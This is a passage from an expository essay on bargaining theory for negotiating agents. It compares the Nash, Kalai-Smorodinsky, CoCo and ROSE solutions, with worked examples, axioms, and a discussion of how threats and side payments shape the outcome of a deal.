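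The equal-loss rule could cause this harm because it ignores the disagreement point, and Han and colleagues measured each group's best result without checking whether the other group would accept it. When there are two parties, counting only acceptable deals in each party's best payoff, as the formulas above do, prevents the harm. The two groups' possible improvements were often lopsided, differing by more than a factor of two in 26% of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictive feature.

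### Should options that nobody chooses affect the deal?

Suppose two companies can divide a profit of 1 in any way, and both care only about money. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give each company half. If a regulator then caps Company 2's share at 0.5, the cap rules out only deals that neither rule selected.

The Nash and egalitarian rules still select (0.5, 0.5). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now selects (2/3, 1/3). Company 1's best payoff is still 1 but Company 2's has fallen to 0.5, so under this rule Company 1 must get twice as much as Company 2. The equal-loss rule now selects (0.75, 0.25).

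*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the principle that removing unchosen options should not change the choice. Nash satisfies it, but Kalai-Smorodinsky does not. The best argument for the principle is that without it, parties can profit from options they never intend to use. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, Company 1 would gain a sixth of the profit by lobbying for the cap. Company 2 might try the reverse by inventing a far-fetched deal that would greatly favor it.

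The argument against the principle is that, with the cap, (0.5, 0.5) gives Company 2 the most it could get but Company 1 only half of what it could get. If a fair compromise requires concessions from both sides, this split is unfair because Company 2 concedes nothing. This argument is reasonable for two people who trust each other's account of the options, but when agents' owners can add or remove options, the risk of manipulation seems the more serious problem.

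The two rules also differ most in the capped problem, by the measure in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026). The paper rescales every two-party problem so that each party's payoffs run from 0 to 1, then measures the straight-line distance between the outcomes that different rules select. In the capped problem, Nash selects (0.5, 1) on this scale and Kalai-Smorodinsky selects (0.67, 0.67), a distance of 0.37. The utilitarian rule, applied to the rescaled payoffs, can be 0.71 away from either.

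Steinerberger also discusses a compromise that Howard Raiffa proposed in 1953. The parties raise their payoffs from zero in tiny steps, and at each step they divide the increase in proportion to what each could still gain. In the capped problem, this process ends at about (0.6, 0.8), between the outcomes that the other two rules select.

### What happens when the parties find a better option

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with *individual monotonicity*, which says that a party should not end up worse off when new options appear and the other party's best payoff stays the same. The Nash rule violates this. Suppose two parties can choose (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery over them. Nash selects (0.75, 0.75). Then (1, 0.7) becomes available. The product of its payoffs is 0.7, versus 0.56 for the old deal, so Nash selects it and the second party's payoff falls from 0.75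 to 0.7. Kalai-Smorodinsky instead mixes the new option with (0, 1) and gives each party 0.77.

If the agents were searching for joint plans under the Nash rule and the second party's agent found the new option first, it would have a reason not to disclose it.

Kalai-Smorodinsky can create the same incentive when a party's best payoff changes. If the regulator lifts the cap, Company 1's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the companies have only gained options. The rule therefore fails *full monotonicity*, which requires that new options never hurt anyone. Under the egalitarian rule, new options never lower the smallest gain, so the rule passes if the original deal gave the parties equal gains.

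The table compares the rules for two parties who can randomise.

| | Pareto optimal | Impartial | Unaffected by rescaling | Independent of irrelevant alternatives | Individual monotonicity | Full monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Nash** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
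| **Egalitarian** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from equal gains |
| **Equal-loss** | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Published tables differ from this one in places. Stastny and colleagues credit Kalai-Smorodinsky with full monotonicity, which the lifted cap disproves. Han and colleagues mark the egalitarian rule as failing independence, but the deal with the largest minimum gain still has the largest minimum gain when other deals are removed. They also mark the equal-loss rule as failing individual monotonicity, but it passes with two parties. Suppose one party gained options, the other party's best payoff stayed the same, and the first party ended up with less. The first party's loss would have grown, so the other party's equal loss would have grown too. Both would be worse off than under the old deal, which is still available.

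### Why the axioms single out one rule

Nash proved that his rule is the only one with the first four properties in the table. Payoffs can be measured from the disagreement point and rescaled so that the deal with the largest product is (1, 1). No available deal can then total more than 2, because mixing a little of such a deal into (1, 1) would raise the product above 1. In a larger problem where the parties can choose any payoffs totaling at most 2, an efficient and impartial rule selects (1, 1) because the problem is symmetric. The real problem is the same one with some unchosen options removed, so by independence the rule must still select (1, 1).

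The proof for Kalai-Smorodinsky works in the opposite direction, by adding options. It rescales the payoffs so that each party's best gain is 1. The efficient deal that gives both parties the same fraction of their best gain is then (*k*, *k*) for some *k*. The proof starts with a smaller problem that contains only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (*k*, *k*) and lotteries over them. This problem is symmetric, so the rule selects (*k*, *k*). Adding the other options back leaves both best payoffs at 1, so by individual monotonicity neither party can end up with less than *k*. Since (*k*, *k*) is efficient, neither can get more than *k* without the other getting less than *k*, so the rule must still select (*k*, *k*).

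The Nash rule extends easily to more than two parties by multiplying all their gains, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not. Suppose A and B divide a pie while C can have its best payoff without reducing what either of them gets. Giving all three the same fraction of their best payoffs would needlessly limit C to half of its best. According to Han and colleagues, Alvin Roth showed in 1979 that with three or more parties, no rule can be efficient, impartial, unaffected by rescaling and individually monotonic. The usual fix is to make the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. C then gets its best payoff and A and B each get half of theirs, but the rule satisfies only a weaker form of monotonicity.

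### How alternating offers lead to the Nash solution

Axioms describe a good deal but don't explain why self-interested agents would agree to it. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed a procedure in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pie. An agent that rejects an offer makes the next one, and each rejection multiplies both agents' eventual payoffs by δ, a number below 1. A δ close to 1 means the agents are patient, or that each rejection carries only a small risk of ending the talks.

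Let *s* be the share that the proposer gets when both agents care only about the size of their shares. An agent that rejects an offer becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth δ*s* to it now. The current proposer therefore offers exactly δ*s* and keeps the rest, so *s* = 1 − δ*s*, and

*s* = 1/(1 + δ).

The other agent accepts at once, since it could not do better by waiting. With δ = 0.5 the proposer gets two thirds of the pie, and as δ approaches 1 its share falls towards one half. This is the only equilibrium in which neither agent relies on a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came.

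An even split doesn't distinguish Nash from the other rules, but the argument works for any frontier. Suppose disagreement is worth zero to both. Let agent 1 always offer the deal (*a*₁, *a*₂) and agent 2 always offer (*c*₁, *c*₂). Each offers the other just enough to prevent a rejection, so *a*₂ = δ*c*₂ and *c*₁ = δ*a*₁. It follows that

*a*₁*a*₂ = δ*a*₁*c*₂ = *c*₁*c*₂.

The two offers have the same Nash product. Along the frontier, the product rises to a peak at the Nash solution and then falls, so the Nash solution lies between the two offers. As δ approaches 1, both offers converge to the Nash solution.

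The pie with the cautious party shows this in numbers.

| δ | Neutral party's share if it offers first | Share if the cautious party offers first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.429 |
| 0.9 | 0.701 | 0.631 |
| 0.99 | 0.670 | 0.663 |

Both columns approach 2/3, the Nash share, and not the 0.618 that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects.

The result depends on the two agents being equally patient. If their discount factors, δ₁ and δ₂, differ and both care only about their shares, agent 1 gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) when it offers first. With δ₁ = 0.99 and δ₂ = 0.98, that is 67% of the total. Both agents are very patient, but agent 2 loses twice as much from each round of delay, so it gets about a third less than it would from an even split. The derivation also assumes that each agent knows what the other would accept, which is often the main uncertainty in a real negotiation.

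Other procedures lead to other rules. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, designed one for relative utilitarianism. Each party proposes an outcome and claims how much it is worth to every party, on that rule's scale from 0 to 1. If all the proposals match, the parties carry them out. If two proposals have different totals, the parties test the one with the higher total. Each party can accept or reject that outcome. A party that rejects it gets its own favourite outcome with a probability equal to the value claimed for that party, and otherwise gets the disagreement outcome. If the proposer claims that an outcome is worth 0.8 to a party when it is really worth 0.6, that party does better to reject it. Exaggerated claims therefore fail, and the parties settle on an outcome with the largest rescaled total. Since a designer can in effect choose the rule by choosing the procedure, the existence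 of a procedure that leads to the Nash solution is a weak argument for Nash.

### When the agents have few outcomes or cannot randomise

Most of these results assume that the agents can choose any lottery over the available deals. Without a shared coin, asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has only two outcomes worth choosing, B and S. They have the same product, so the Nash rule is tied between them. Kalai-Smorodinsky is also tied, because each outcome gives one principal its best payoff and the other principal half of its best payoff. The egalitarian rule still selects S, and the utilitarian and equal-loss rules select B.

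An arbitrator can break a tie however it likes, but two agents trained separately by their owners may break it differently and end up with (0, 0). If they meet repeatedly, they can take turns instead of flipping a coin, but they then have to agree on who goes first.

Equal treatment can also conflict with efficiency. In an example from Peitler, the only outcomes are (1, 0.9), (0.9, 1) and (0, 0). A rule that requires equal payoffs in symmetric problems like this one must select (0, 0), the worst outcome for both. Without lotteries, an impartial rule can only treat the two good outcomes as equally acceptable and leave the choice between them open.

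In another example, each party can get up to 1, but at least one must get 0.5 or less. A standard extension of Kalai-Smorodinsky selects (0.5, 0.5), although (1, 0.5) would help one party without hurting the other. The Nash rule selects both (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If the parties can use lotteries, both rules select (0.75, 0.75), the average payoffs from a fair coin toss between (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

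Peitler thinks it is irrational for an arbitrator to prefer the toss to both of its possible results, as Harsanyi's judge would. He suggests imagining a toss made in secret, so that nobody can be comforted by having had a fair chance, and asking whether it still seems better. The objection is weaker when two principals have no arbitrator, because a toss may be the only arrangement both will sign.

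### Which rules people and agents follow

There is little direct evidence about which rule people follow. An experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello compared Nash with Kalai's proportional rule, which becomes the egalitarian rule when the weights are equal. Steinerberger cites the experiment as some evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky than to Nash, but given the rules it compared, it counts against Nash more than it supports Kalai-Smorodinsky.

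Professional arbitrators seem to compromise less than any of these rules would suggest, though they mostly decide who is right under a contract rather than how to share a gain. Peitler quotes the American Arbitration Association as saying that it decides clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases.

*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* compared the utilitarian, egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules in simulations of software agents. Two agents cross a map to different destinations, and at some places they lose less time if they pass through together. For each pair of journeys, the researchers computed the efficient equilibria, and each rule selected a lottery over them. The researchers measured gains as the time saved compared with travelling alone. A lottery over at most two equilibria was always enough, because the efficient frontier is made of straight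 lines between neighbouring equilibria.

The researchers ran thousands of journeys on standard test maps and compared the rules whenever a pair of agents had more than one equilibrium. Individual travel times were nearly identical under all four rules. Total travel time was lowest under the utilitarian rule and highest under the egalitarian rule. When more than half of the places on the map rewarded cooperation, the worst equilibrium became much worse than the best possible plan. Coordinating on a good equilibrium therefore mattered more than which rule the agents used to choose it.

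The researchers conclude that agents can adopt a shared goal, such as the lowest total time, without each giving up much. This is encouraging for agents that share a route, since most of what helps one helps the other, but it is weaker evidence about price negotiations, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Average travel times could also hide individual journeys in which one agent did much worse under one rule than under another.

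### Bargaining without stated payoffs

All of these rules need numerical payoffs, which principals may be unable or unwilling to provide. Someone may prefer an earlier delivery date but be unable to say by how much. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for a mediator who knows only each party's ideal outcome and the direction in which it would most like to move from the current proposal.

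The mediator starts with any proposal and adjusts it repeatedly. At each step, every party pulls the proposal in its preferred direction, with a strength equal to the distance between the proposal and its ideal outcome. If *x* is the current proposal, *x*ᵢ is party *i*'s ideal, *v*ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in its preferred direction and α is a small step size, the next proposal is

*x* + α × (the sum over all parties of |*x* − *x*ᵢ| *v*ᵢ).

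Suppose two parties, whose ideals are 0 and 1, choose a number in that range. At a proposal of 0.8, the party whose ideal is 0 pulls down with a strength of 0.8, and the other pulls up with a strength of 0.2. The proposal falls until the pulls balance at 0.5. If both always pulled with equal strength, their pulls would cancel out at every proposal, so the mediator's arbitrary starting point would decide the result.

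The mediator can estimate each party's direction without asking for it outright. It can suggest small changes, ask each party whether it prefers them, and apply existing algorithms to the answers.

Gupta and colleagues prove that no method that uses only directions can always find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the example, if the party whose ideal is 0 has a loss of *x*², the other has a loss of (*x* − 1)², and each loses 1 if they disagree, both rules select 0.5. If the first party's loss is *x*⁴ instead, it still ranks all the numbers in the same order and still prefers to move towards 0, but Nash selects about 0.60 and Kalai-Smorodinsky 0.62. A mediator who sees only directions cannot tell the two cases apart, so it can't give the right answer in both. The new method gives 0.5 in each case.

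Gupta and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a party can't change the result by distorting its payoffs if its ranking of outcomes stays the same. In one experiment, ten agents chose positions on a plane, and each wanted to be near the centre, close to its own group and away from the other group. All three methods found balanced arrangements. When the researchers distorted one group's payoffs, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky results shifted sharply in that group's favour, but the new method's result did not.

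In another experiment, a mediator divided a fund among up to 50 stocks for ten investors with different time horizons and attitudes to risk. It used only the investors' answers to comparisons. The result came closer to the one from exact directions as the number of comparisons per investor at each step rose from 1 to 10,000, and more stocks required more comparisons. Unlike people, software agents could answer that many questions.

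The method measures how far a proposal is from each party's ideal, and that distance depends on how the mediator describes the options. If a deal covers price and delivery time, measuring time in hours instead of days makes differences in time count for 24 times as much. Parties can also gain by misstating their ideals. If two parties truthfully reported ideals of 0.4 and 1, the mediator would settle on 0.7. If the first party instead claimed an ideal of 0, the mediator would settle on 0.5, which is much closer to that party's true ideal.

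The payoffs that the method discards can also carry useful information. Changing *x*² to *x*⁴ doesn't alter how the party ranks outcomes that involve no risk, but it does alter which gambles the party would accept, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions depend on that difference. The proof that the method converges requires smooth costs that curve upwards everywhere, so that each party has a single ideal outcome and likes outcomes steadily less as they move away from it. A choice between two concerts has no directions to follow, so the mediator would first have to turn it into a choice of probabilities.

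## How should threats and side payments count?

A seller who would accept $30 and a buyer who would pay $70 settle on $50 under all four bargaining rules described above. If another customer offers the seller $40, the price rises to $55. Suppose instead that there is no other customer, but the buyer will post a false review that costs the seller $20 if the talks fail. Refusing to sell then leaves the seller with the equivalent of $10, so the same rules give a price of $40.

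Both changes work by moving the disagreement point, which is an input to the rules. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote a distinction that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten drew in 1972. Threats are *fixed* if the situation determines what each party gets without a deal. They are *variable* if each party can choose how to retaliate and commit to it. The rival offer is fixed because it is part of the situation, and the threatened review is variable because the buyer chooses to threaten it.

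### Choosing a threat before bargaining

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his bargaining theory to variable threats. Each party first commits to a threat, the strategy it will follow if there is no deal. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then apply the Nash bargaining solution. Each can foresee this second step, so it chooses the threat that will lead to the best deal for itself.

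In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the row principal loses two units along the frontier for each unit the column principal gains. The Nash solution therefore gives the row principal twice the column principal's gain over the disagreement point. The table shows the final deal for each pair of threats.

| | Column agent threatens B | Column agent threatens S |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent threatens B** | 4, 1 | 3, 1.5 |
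| **Row agent threatens S** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the other side threatens, the row principal does better by threatening B and the column principal by threatening S. If the agents carried out both threats, they would get (0, 0), so the final deal is a fair coin toss, worth (3, 1.5). The earlier calculations assumed this disagreement point, but here it follows from each side's decision to insist on its favourite.

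The equilibrium payoffs of this threat game are always unique, because a threat that improves the final deal for one party worsens it for the other. But the parties must be able to commit to their threats. If talks failed, the row agent would rather match on S and get 2 than insist on B and get 0. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the talks as alternating offers with a risk of breakdown, both with and without commitment. Their results matched the standard ones only under added assumptions, which the standard analysis had evidently made without stating them. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Commitment may also be easier for software than for people, since a developer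 can build an agent that carries out its threats even when doing so leaves it worse off.

### When the parties can pay each other

A side payment can make a deal better for both sides. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors who each choose between a beach and an airport. The first vendor makes more from each customer. If the first takes the beach and the second takes the airport, the first earns $600 and the second earns $80. If they swap places, they earn $240 and $200, and if they share the beach, they earn $300 and $100.

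If the vendors cannot pay each other, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for the beach, which gives them $420 and $140 on average. If they can, the first vendor always takes the beach and pays the other $160, which leaves them with $440 and $240.

Side payments also make the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian bargaining rules select the same outcome. When one party can pay the other, every dollar one gives up goes to the other, so the payoff frontier is a straight line that is symmetric between them. All three rules then maximise the total payoff and raise both parties' payoffs equally from the disagreement point. The parties act as the utilitarian rule prescribes and use the payment to divide the proceeds. Unlike the payments a mediator uses to steer learners, this payment is a permanent part of the deal.

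Not everyone gains when payments become possible. If the payoffs in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky are in dollars and the principals can pay each other, the agents always play B and the row principal pays the column principal $1.50, which leaves each with $2.50. The total rises from $4.50 under the fair coin to $5, but the row principal gets 50 cents less than under the coin, so it has a reason to oppose payments.

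### The cooperative-competitive value

Let *M* be the largest total the parties can reach, and let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. Splitting the gain equally gives the first party

*t*₁ + (*M* − *t*₁ − *t*₂)/2 = *M*/2 + (*t*₁ − *t*₂)/2.

The choice of threats does not change *M*. The parties therefore choose their threats in a zero-sum game, in which the first tries to make *t*₁ − *t*₂ as large as possible and the second tries to make it as small as possible.

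Kalai and Kalai use this to split any two-player game into two parts. If *A* and *B* are the tables of the two players' payoffs, then

(*A*, *B*) = ((*A* + *B*)/2, (*A* + *B*)/2) + ((*A* − *B*)/2, (*B* − *A*)/2).

In the first part the players have identical payoffs, so they choose the cell with the highest payoff. The second part is zero-sum, so it has a single value that each side can guarantee itself. The *cooperative-competitive value*, or *CoCo value*, is the sum of the two results. The players carry out only the first part and use the second to calculate the payment.

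Here is a version of the hot-dog example with simpler numbers. Alone at a site, Alice earns 200 at the beach or 100 at the airport, and Bob earns 100 or 50. If they share a site, each earns half of what they would earn there alone.

| Alice | Bob | Alice earns | Bob earns | Shared part, (*A* + *B*)/2 | Competitive part for Alice, (*A* − *B*)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | Beach | 100 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
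| Beach | Airport | 200 | 50 | 125 | 75 |
| Airport | Beach | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Airport | Airport | 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

The shared part is largest, at 125 each, when Alice takes the beach and Bob takes the airport. In the competitive part, Alice does better at the beach wherever Bob goes, and Bob limits her gain most by going there too. The competitive part is then worth 25 to Alice and −25 to Bob. The CoCo value is 125 + 25 = 150 for Alice and 125 − 25 = 100 for Bob. Alice earns 200 at the beach and Bob earns 50 at the airport, so Alice pays Bob 50.

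Bob's payment is half of the 100 that Alice would lose if he came to the beach. He gives up nothing by staying away, because he would earn 50 either at the airport or by sharing the beach. In Kalai and Kalai's own longer version, the weaker vendor would earn $50 by sharing the beach but only $40 at the airport, so $10 of its $55 payment makes up for lost sales. The other $45 is half of the $90 gain from separating.

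The CoCo value is also easy to compute. Finding the best cell takes one pass through the table, and a linear program solves the zero-sum part. By contrast, finding the Nash equilibrium with the greatest welfare is NP-hard.

### The axioms behind it

Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only rule for two players that satisfies six conditions:

- *Pareto efficiency*: the players reach the largest possible total.
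- *Shift invariance*: if a player gets an extra $100 whatever happens, its value rises by $100 and the other's stays the same.
- *Payoff dominance*: a player that gets more than the other in every outcome has at least as high a value.
- *Invariance to redundant strategies*: adding a strategy that only copies a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
- *Monotonicity in actions*: losing an option never helps a player.
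- *Monotonicity in information*: knowing less never helps a player.

The last condition matters only when players have private information. Without private information, the proof runs as follows. We shift the payoffs so that the CoCo value is (0, 0). Player 1 then has a strategy that guarantees it at least as much as player 2 gets. Next, we give player 2 an extra action that pays both players 0. This cannot hurt player 2, and the largest total is still 0, so it cannot help player 1. We then remove all of player 1's options except the strategy with the guarantee, and this cannot help player 1 either. In the remaining game, player 1 never gets less than player 2, so payoff dominance gives it at least half of the largest total, which is 0. Since neither change can raise player 1's value, its value in the original game must also be at least 0. The same argument works for player 2, and since the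 two values add up to 0, both are 0.

The case for the CoCo value relies heavily on monotonicity in actions, which Kalai and Kalai defend with an example. Two neighbours share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gains 1 and the other gains 5. If both water it or neither does, they gain nothing. The CoCo value is (3, 3), so one waters and the other pays 2. Now suppose the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks. The first would water the lawn anyway to gain 1, so the second could refuse to pay and get 5. If a rule gave the second neighbour 5 in this case, each neighbour would want to break its own sprinkler first. The CoCo value stays at (3, 3) after the sprinkler breaks, so neither neighbour gains by breaking one.

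They admit this can look wrong in other settings. If the first neighbour owns the lawn and the second only enjoys the view, a demand for payment seems unreasonable. The payoffs are the same in both stories, so a formula that uses only payoffs must treat them the same way.

The CoCo value ignores threats that would hurt the threatener more than the target. Suppose the first player chooses between an outcome of (2, 2) and one of (2, 0). It can take 2 from the other player without hurting itself, and the CoCo value is (3, 1). If the second outcome is (−10, 0) instead, the CoCo value is (2, 2). A common alternative measures gains from each player's security value, the most that player can guarantee itself. It gives (3, 1) in both cases because the second player's security value is 0 in both. Using security values as the disagreement point can therefore reward threats that no sensible player would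 carry out.

### What a shared currency requires

The CoCo value applies only if the players can pay each other and each gets the same benefit from every extra dollar, a condition called *transferable utility*. Each player states its payoffs as the amounts of money it would accept instead, so no player can count for more in the total by multiplying its payoffs by five, as the column principal could earlier. But the condition rules out risk-averse players, and it becomes unrealistic when the sums are large compared with what a player owns. The players must also be able to make binding agreements.

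Private information adds another limit. In another version of Kalai and Kalai's example, the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy ones. If only the weaker vendor knows the forecast, sharing it raises the expected total from $240 to $260, and that vendor gets all of the extra $20. If only the stronger vendor knows it, that vendor gains $30 and the weaker one loses $10, because knowing the forecast also makes the stronger vendor a more dangerous competitor.

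Kalai and Kalai show that players will agree to such an arrangement if everyone can check the relevant facts afterwards, such as whether it rained. The result does not cover private tastes, such as how much an owner enjoys a painting, because others cannot observe them. Many principals' reservation prices (the lowest price they would accept as sellers or the highest they would pay as buyers) are more like private tastes than facts everyone can check.

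### The link to the Shapley value and the Nash solution

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide money among any number of parties. Suppose the parties join a project one at a time and each is paid the amount by which it raises the project's worth. A party's *Shapley value* is its average payment over all possible orders of joining.

Suppose companies A, B and C can earn 120 together, A and B can earn 60 without C, and no other group can earn anything. C adds 60 if it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible joining orders, and otherwise adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 20. A and B get 50 each.

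The CoCo value is a Shapley value in which a party's worth on its own is what it would get in the competitive game. Alone, Alice is worth 25 and Bob is worth −25, and together the two hot-dog vendors are worth 250. Alice adds 25 if she joins first and 250 − (−25) = 275 if she joins second, which averages to 150, as before. With more than two parties, each group's worth depends on how well it would do in a contest against everyone else.

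Harsanyi reached the same result in 1963 by extending Nash's theory of threats to more than two players. His solution also covers games without money. A researcher who writes as Diffractor rediscovered it by starting from the CoCo value, and explained the connection in *Unifying Bargaining*, a sequence of blog posts.

The agents can create a common currency by choosing a point on the Pareto frontier and using the rate at which one party's payoff trades against the other's there. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the row principal loses two units for each unit the column principal gains, so the column principal's payoffs are doubled. The payoffs are then (4, 2) for B and (2, 4) for S, and the CoCo value is (3, 3). Halving the column principal's payoff again gives (3, 1.5), which the agents can reach without a payment by flipping a fair coin to choose between B and S. Nash's theory of threats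 selected the same deal.

The CoCo value, the Shapley value and the Nash bargaining solution are special cases of one solution, although the sequence's summary describes them as equivalent. This solution reduces to the Nash bargaining solution when nobody gets anything unless everyone agrees on a deal, and to the CoCo value when two players can pay each other. It may not be unique when there are three or more players who can't pay each other.

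Economists have reached similar results. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) give a simple formula for any number of players and prove that it is the only one that meets a short list of axioms. Their value matches the CoCo value in two-player games, and they credit Nash with the key idea. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) turns a similar decomposition into an axiom for bargaining rules and proves that, among rules unaffected by rescaling payoffs, only the Nash solution satisfies it. This gives principals who like the CoCo value a reason to prefer the Nash solution to Kalai-Smorodinsky, which is also unaffected by rescaling.

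Ray and Vohra (2024) treat what a group could earn by itself as the minimum that a deal must give it, rather than as a starting point for dividing the gains. In the example with three companies, an equal split gives A and B a total of 80. They could earn only 60 without C, so their threat to leave changes nothing and each company gets 40.

### Paying whoever can do the most harm

If an agent can inflict $1,000 of harm at no cost to itself, the CoCo value entitles it to $500 for holding back. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor (2022) objects that agents who expect this rule have a reason to invent nastier ways to hurt each other, even if they never use them.

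Suppose Bob finds a rumour that would cost Alice 80 if he spread it. He could now share the beach and spread the rumour, leaving Alice with 20 and himself with 50. The CoCo value changes from (150, 100) to (110, 140). Alice still brings in four fifths of the money, but Bob takes more than half of it. If Alice finds an equally harmful rumour about Bob, the value returns to (150, 100), and both have wasted whatever they spent finding the rumours.

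One commenter on the sequence replied that the rule's ugliness does not make it wrong. The commenter argued that people's payoffs already include empathy, and that morality reflects a bargain people have already reached and do not want to reopen. The point about empathy has some force, because the rumour would gain Bob nothing if harming Alice pained him as much as losing 80 himself. But an agent built to pursue only its principal's profit would give no weight to Alice's loss unless its designers built that in.

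Diffractor traces the problem to monotonicity in actions, the assumption that gaining an option never leaves a player worse off. In Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel cannot swerve, so a sensible opponent swerves. If the driver gains the ability to swerve, the opponent can demand that the driver swerve some of the time, which may leave the driver worse off. Similarly, Alice might pay a lot to avoid harm that Bob cannot help causing, but that is no reason to pay him when he could choose not to cause it. Another commenter answered that a driver with a steering wheel can still commit to driving straight, so the CoCo value does not depend on an absurd assumption. This is correct if commitments are easy, but then both drivers can make them.

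An alternative is to require that the disagreement point be an equilibrium, so that each side's fallback is its best reply to the other's. Bob's rumour then has no effect, because spreading it earns him nothing if the talks have already failed. The difficulty is that there may be several equilibria. Three of the four outcomes in the hot-dog table qualify, and they lead to different payments:

| Fallback | Payoffs without a deal | Alice's payment to Bob |
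|---|---|---|
| Alice at the beach, Bob at the airport | 200, 50 | 0 |
| Both at the beach | 100, 50 | 50 |
| Alice at the airport, Bob at the beach | 100, 100 | 75 |

The vendors would have to bargain over the fallback before they could bargain over the deal.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor then proposed the *ROSE value*, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. It also assumes that the players can pay each other, but it replaces the contest in which each tries to hurt the other. One player, chosen at random, has the *initiative* and commits to a move. The other player would reply with whatever was best for itself, so the first pays it just enough to choose the reply with the largest total instead. The first player's claim is the most it can earn in this way:

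*S*₁ = the maximum, over player 1's moves, of (the largest total after that move − player 2's best payoff after that move).

The second player then proposes the joint plan with the largest total of all, gives the first player its claim and keeps the rest. Averaging over who has the initiative gives player 1

*M*/2 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2.

If Alice has the initiative, she goes to the beach. Bob can then earn only 50 at either site, so she sends him to the airport and claims 200 of their combined 250. If Bob has the initiative, he goes to the beach. Alice can then earn 100 at either site, so he pays her a negligible amount to go to the airport and claims 100. Alice then proposes that they swap places, gives him his 100 and keeps 150. Averaging the two cases gives Alice 175 and Bob 75, so Alice pays Bob 25 of the 200 she earns at the beach.

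Bob's rumour does not change this, because it would lower Alice's payoff by 80 whether she replied selfishly or cooperatively, so it would not widen the gap that determines Bob's claim. Diffractor proves more generally that the ROSE value stays the same if every player gets buttons that destroy chosen amounts of the others' payoffs, however powerful the buttons are. The proof assumes that players can press the buttons alongside any move without lowering their own payoffs.

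| | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| **Hot dogs** | 150, 100 | 175, 75 |
| **Hot dogs, and Bob has a rumour** | 110, 140 | 175, 75 |
| **Shared lawn** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Shared lawn, second sprinkler broken** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |

In the last row, the second neighbour gains 2 under ROSE by breaking its own sprinkler, which is possible because ROSE gives up monotonicity in actions. The CoCo value gives agents an incentive to acquire weapons, while ROSE can give them an incentive to disable themselves. With powerful AI agents, the first incentive seems more dangerous, but a company that gains by making its agent unable to compromise can also do harm.

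Diffractor also proves that ROSE reaches the largest total, gives every player at least its security value and responds only slightly to small changes in payoffs. If one player can only pay, ROSE is the only rule that meets five conditions, including resistance to the destructive buttons. No equally convincing proof exists for games in which both players can act.

The first attempt to extend ROSE to larger groups combined it with the Shapley value. It failed in an example where one player is a bomb that prefers to explode but would accept a dollar not to. The method gave the bomb too little, so it would have exploded. The second and final version averages over every order in which the players could take the initiative.

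### Where ROSE falls short

Agents can still profit from *conditional* threats, which punish only some replies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma shown earlier, the ROSE value is (3, 3). A player with the initiative can defect and claim 3, since the other player would get 1 by defecting in return and so must receive at least 1 to cooperate. Suppose the row player gains a new move that lets it defect and, if the column player also defects, destroy the column player's payoff of 1. The column player now gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so the row player can claim 4, and the ROSE value becomes (3.5, 2.5).

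ROSE at least limits the gain, since it never gives a player more than the highest payoff it could get in the game without payments. If the new move destroyed 100 instead of 1, the ROSE value would still be (3.5, 2.5), while the CoCo value would be (5, 1). Banning conditional threats is hard, because a threat to punish every reply but one can look much like an offer to reward that reply. Some agents may instead avoid the damage by adopting surrogate goals, which give a threatener something harmless to target.

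ROSE can also leave sellers with no real profit. One commenter described a baker who has already made some bread and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The baker values both options equally, so under ROSE the customer need pay only a cent. If they bargained before the baker spent $1 on ingredients, the customer would pay $1.01. If the customer also has to agree to a specific price before any sale can happen, ROSE sets the price halfway between the least the baker would accept and the most the customer would pay, as the older rules do. Two developers who describe the same sale differently could therefore get very different prices from the same rule.

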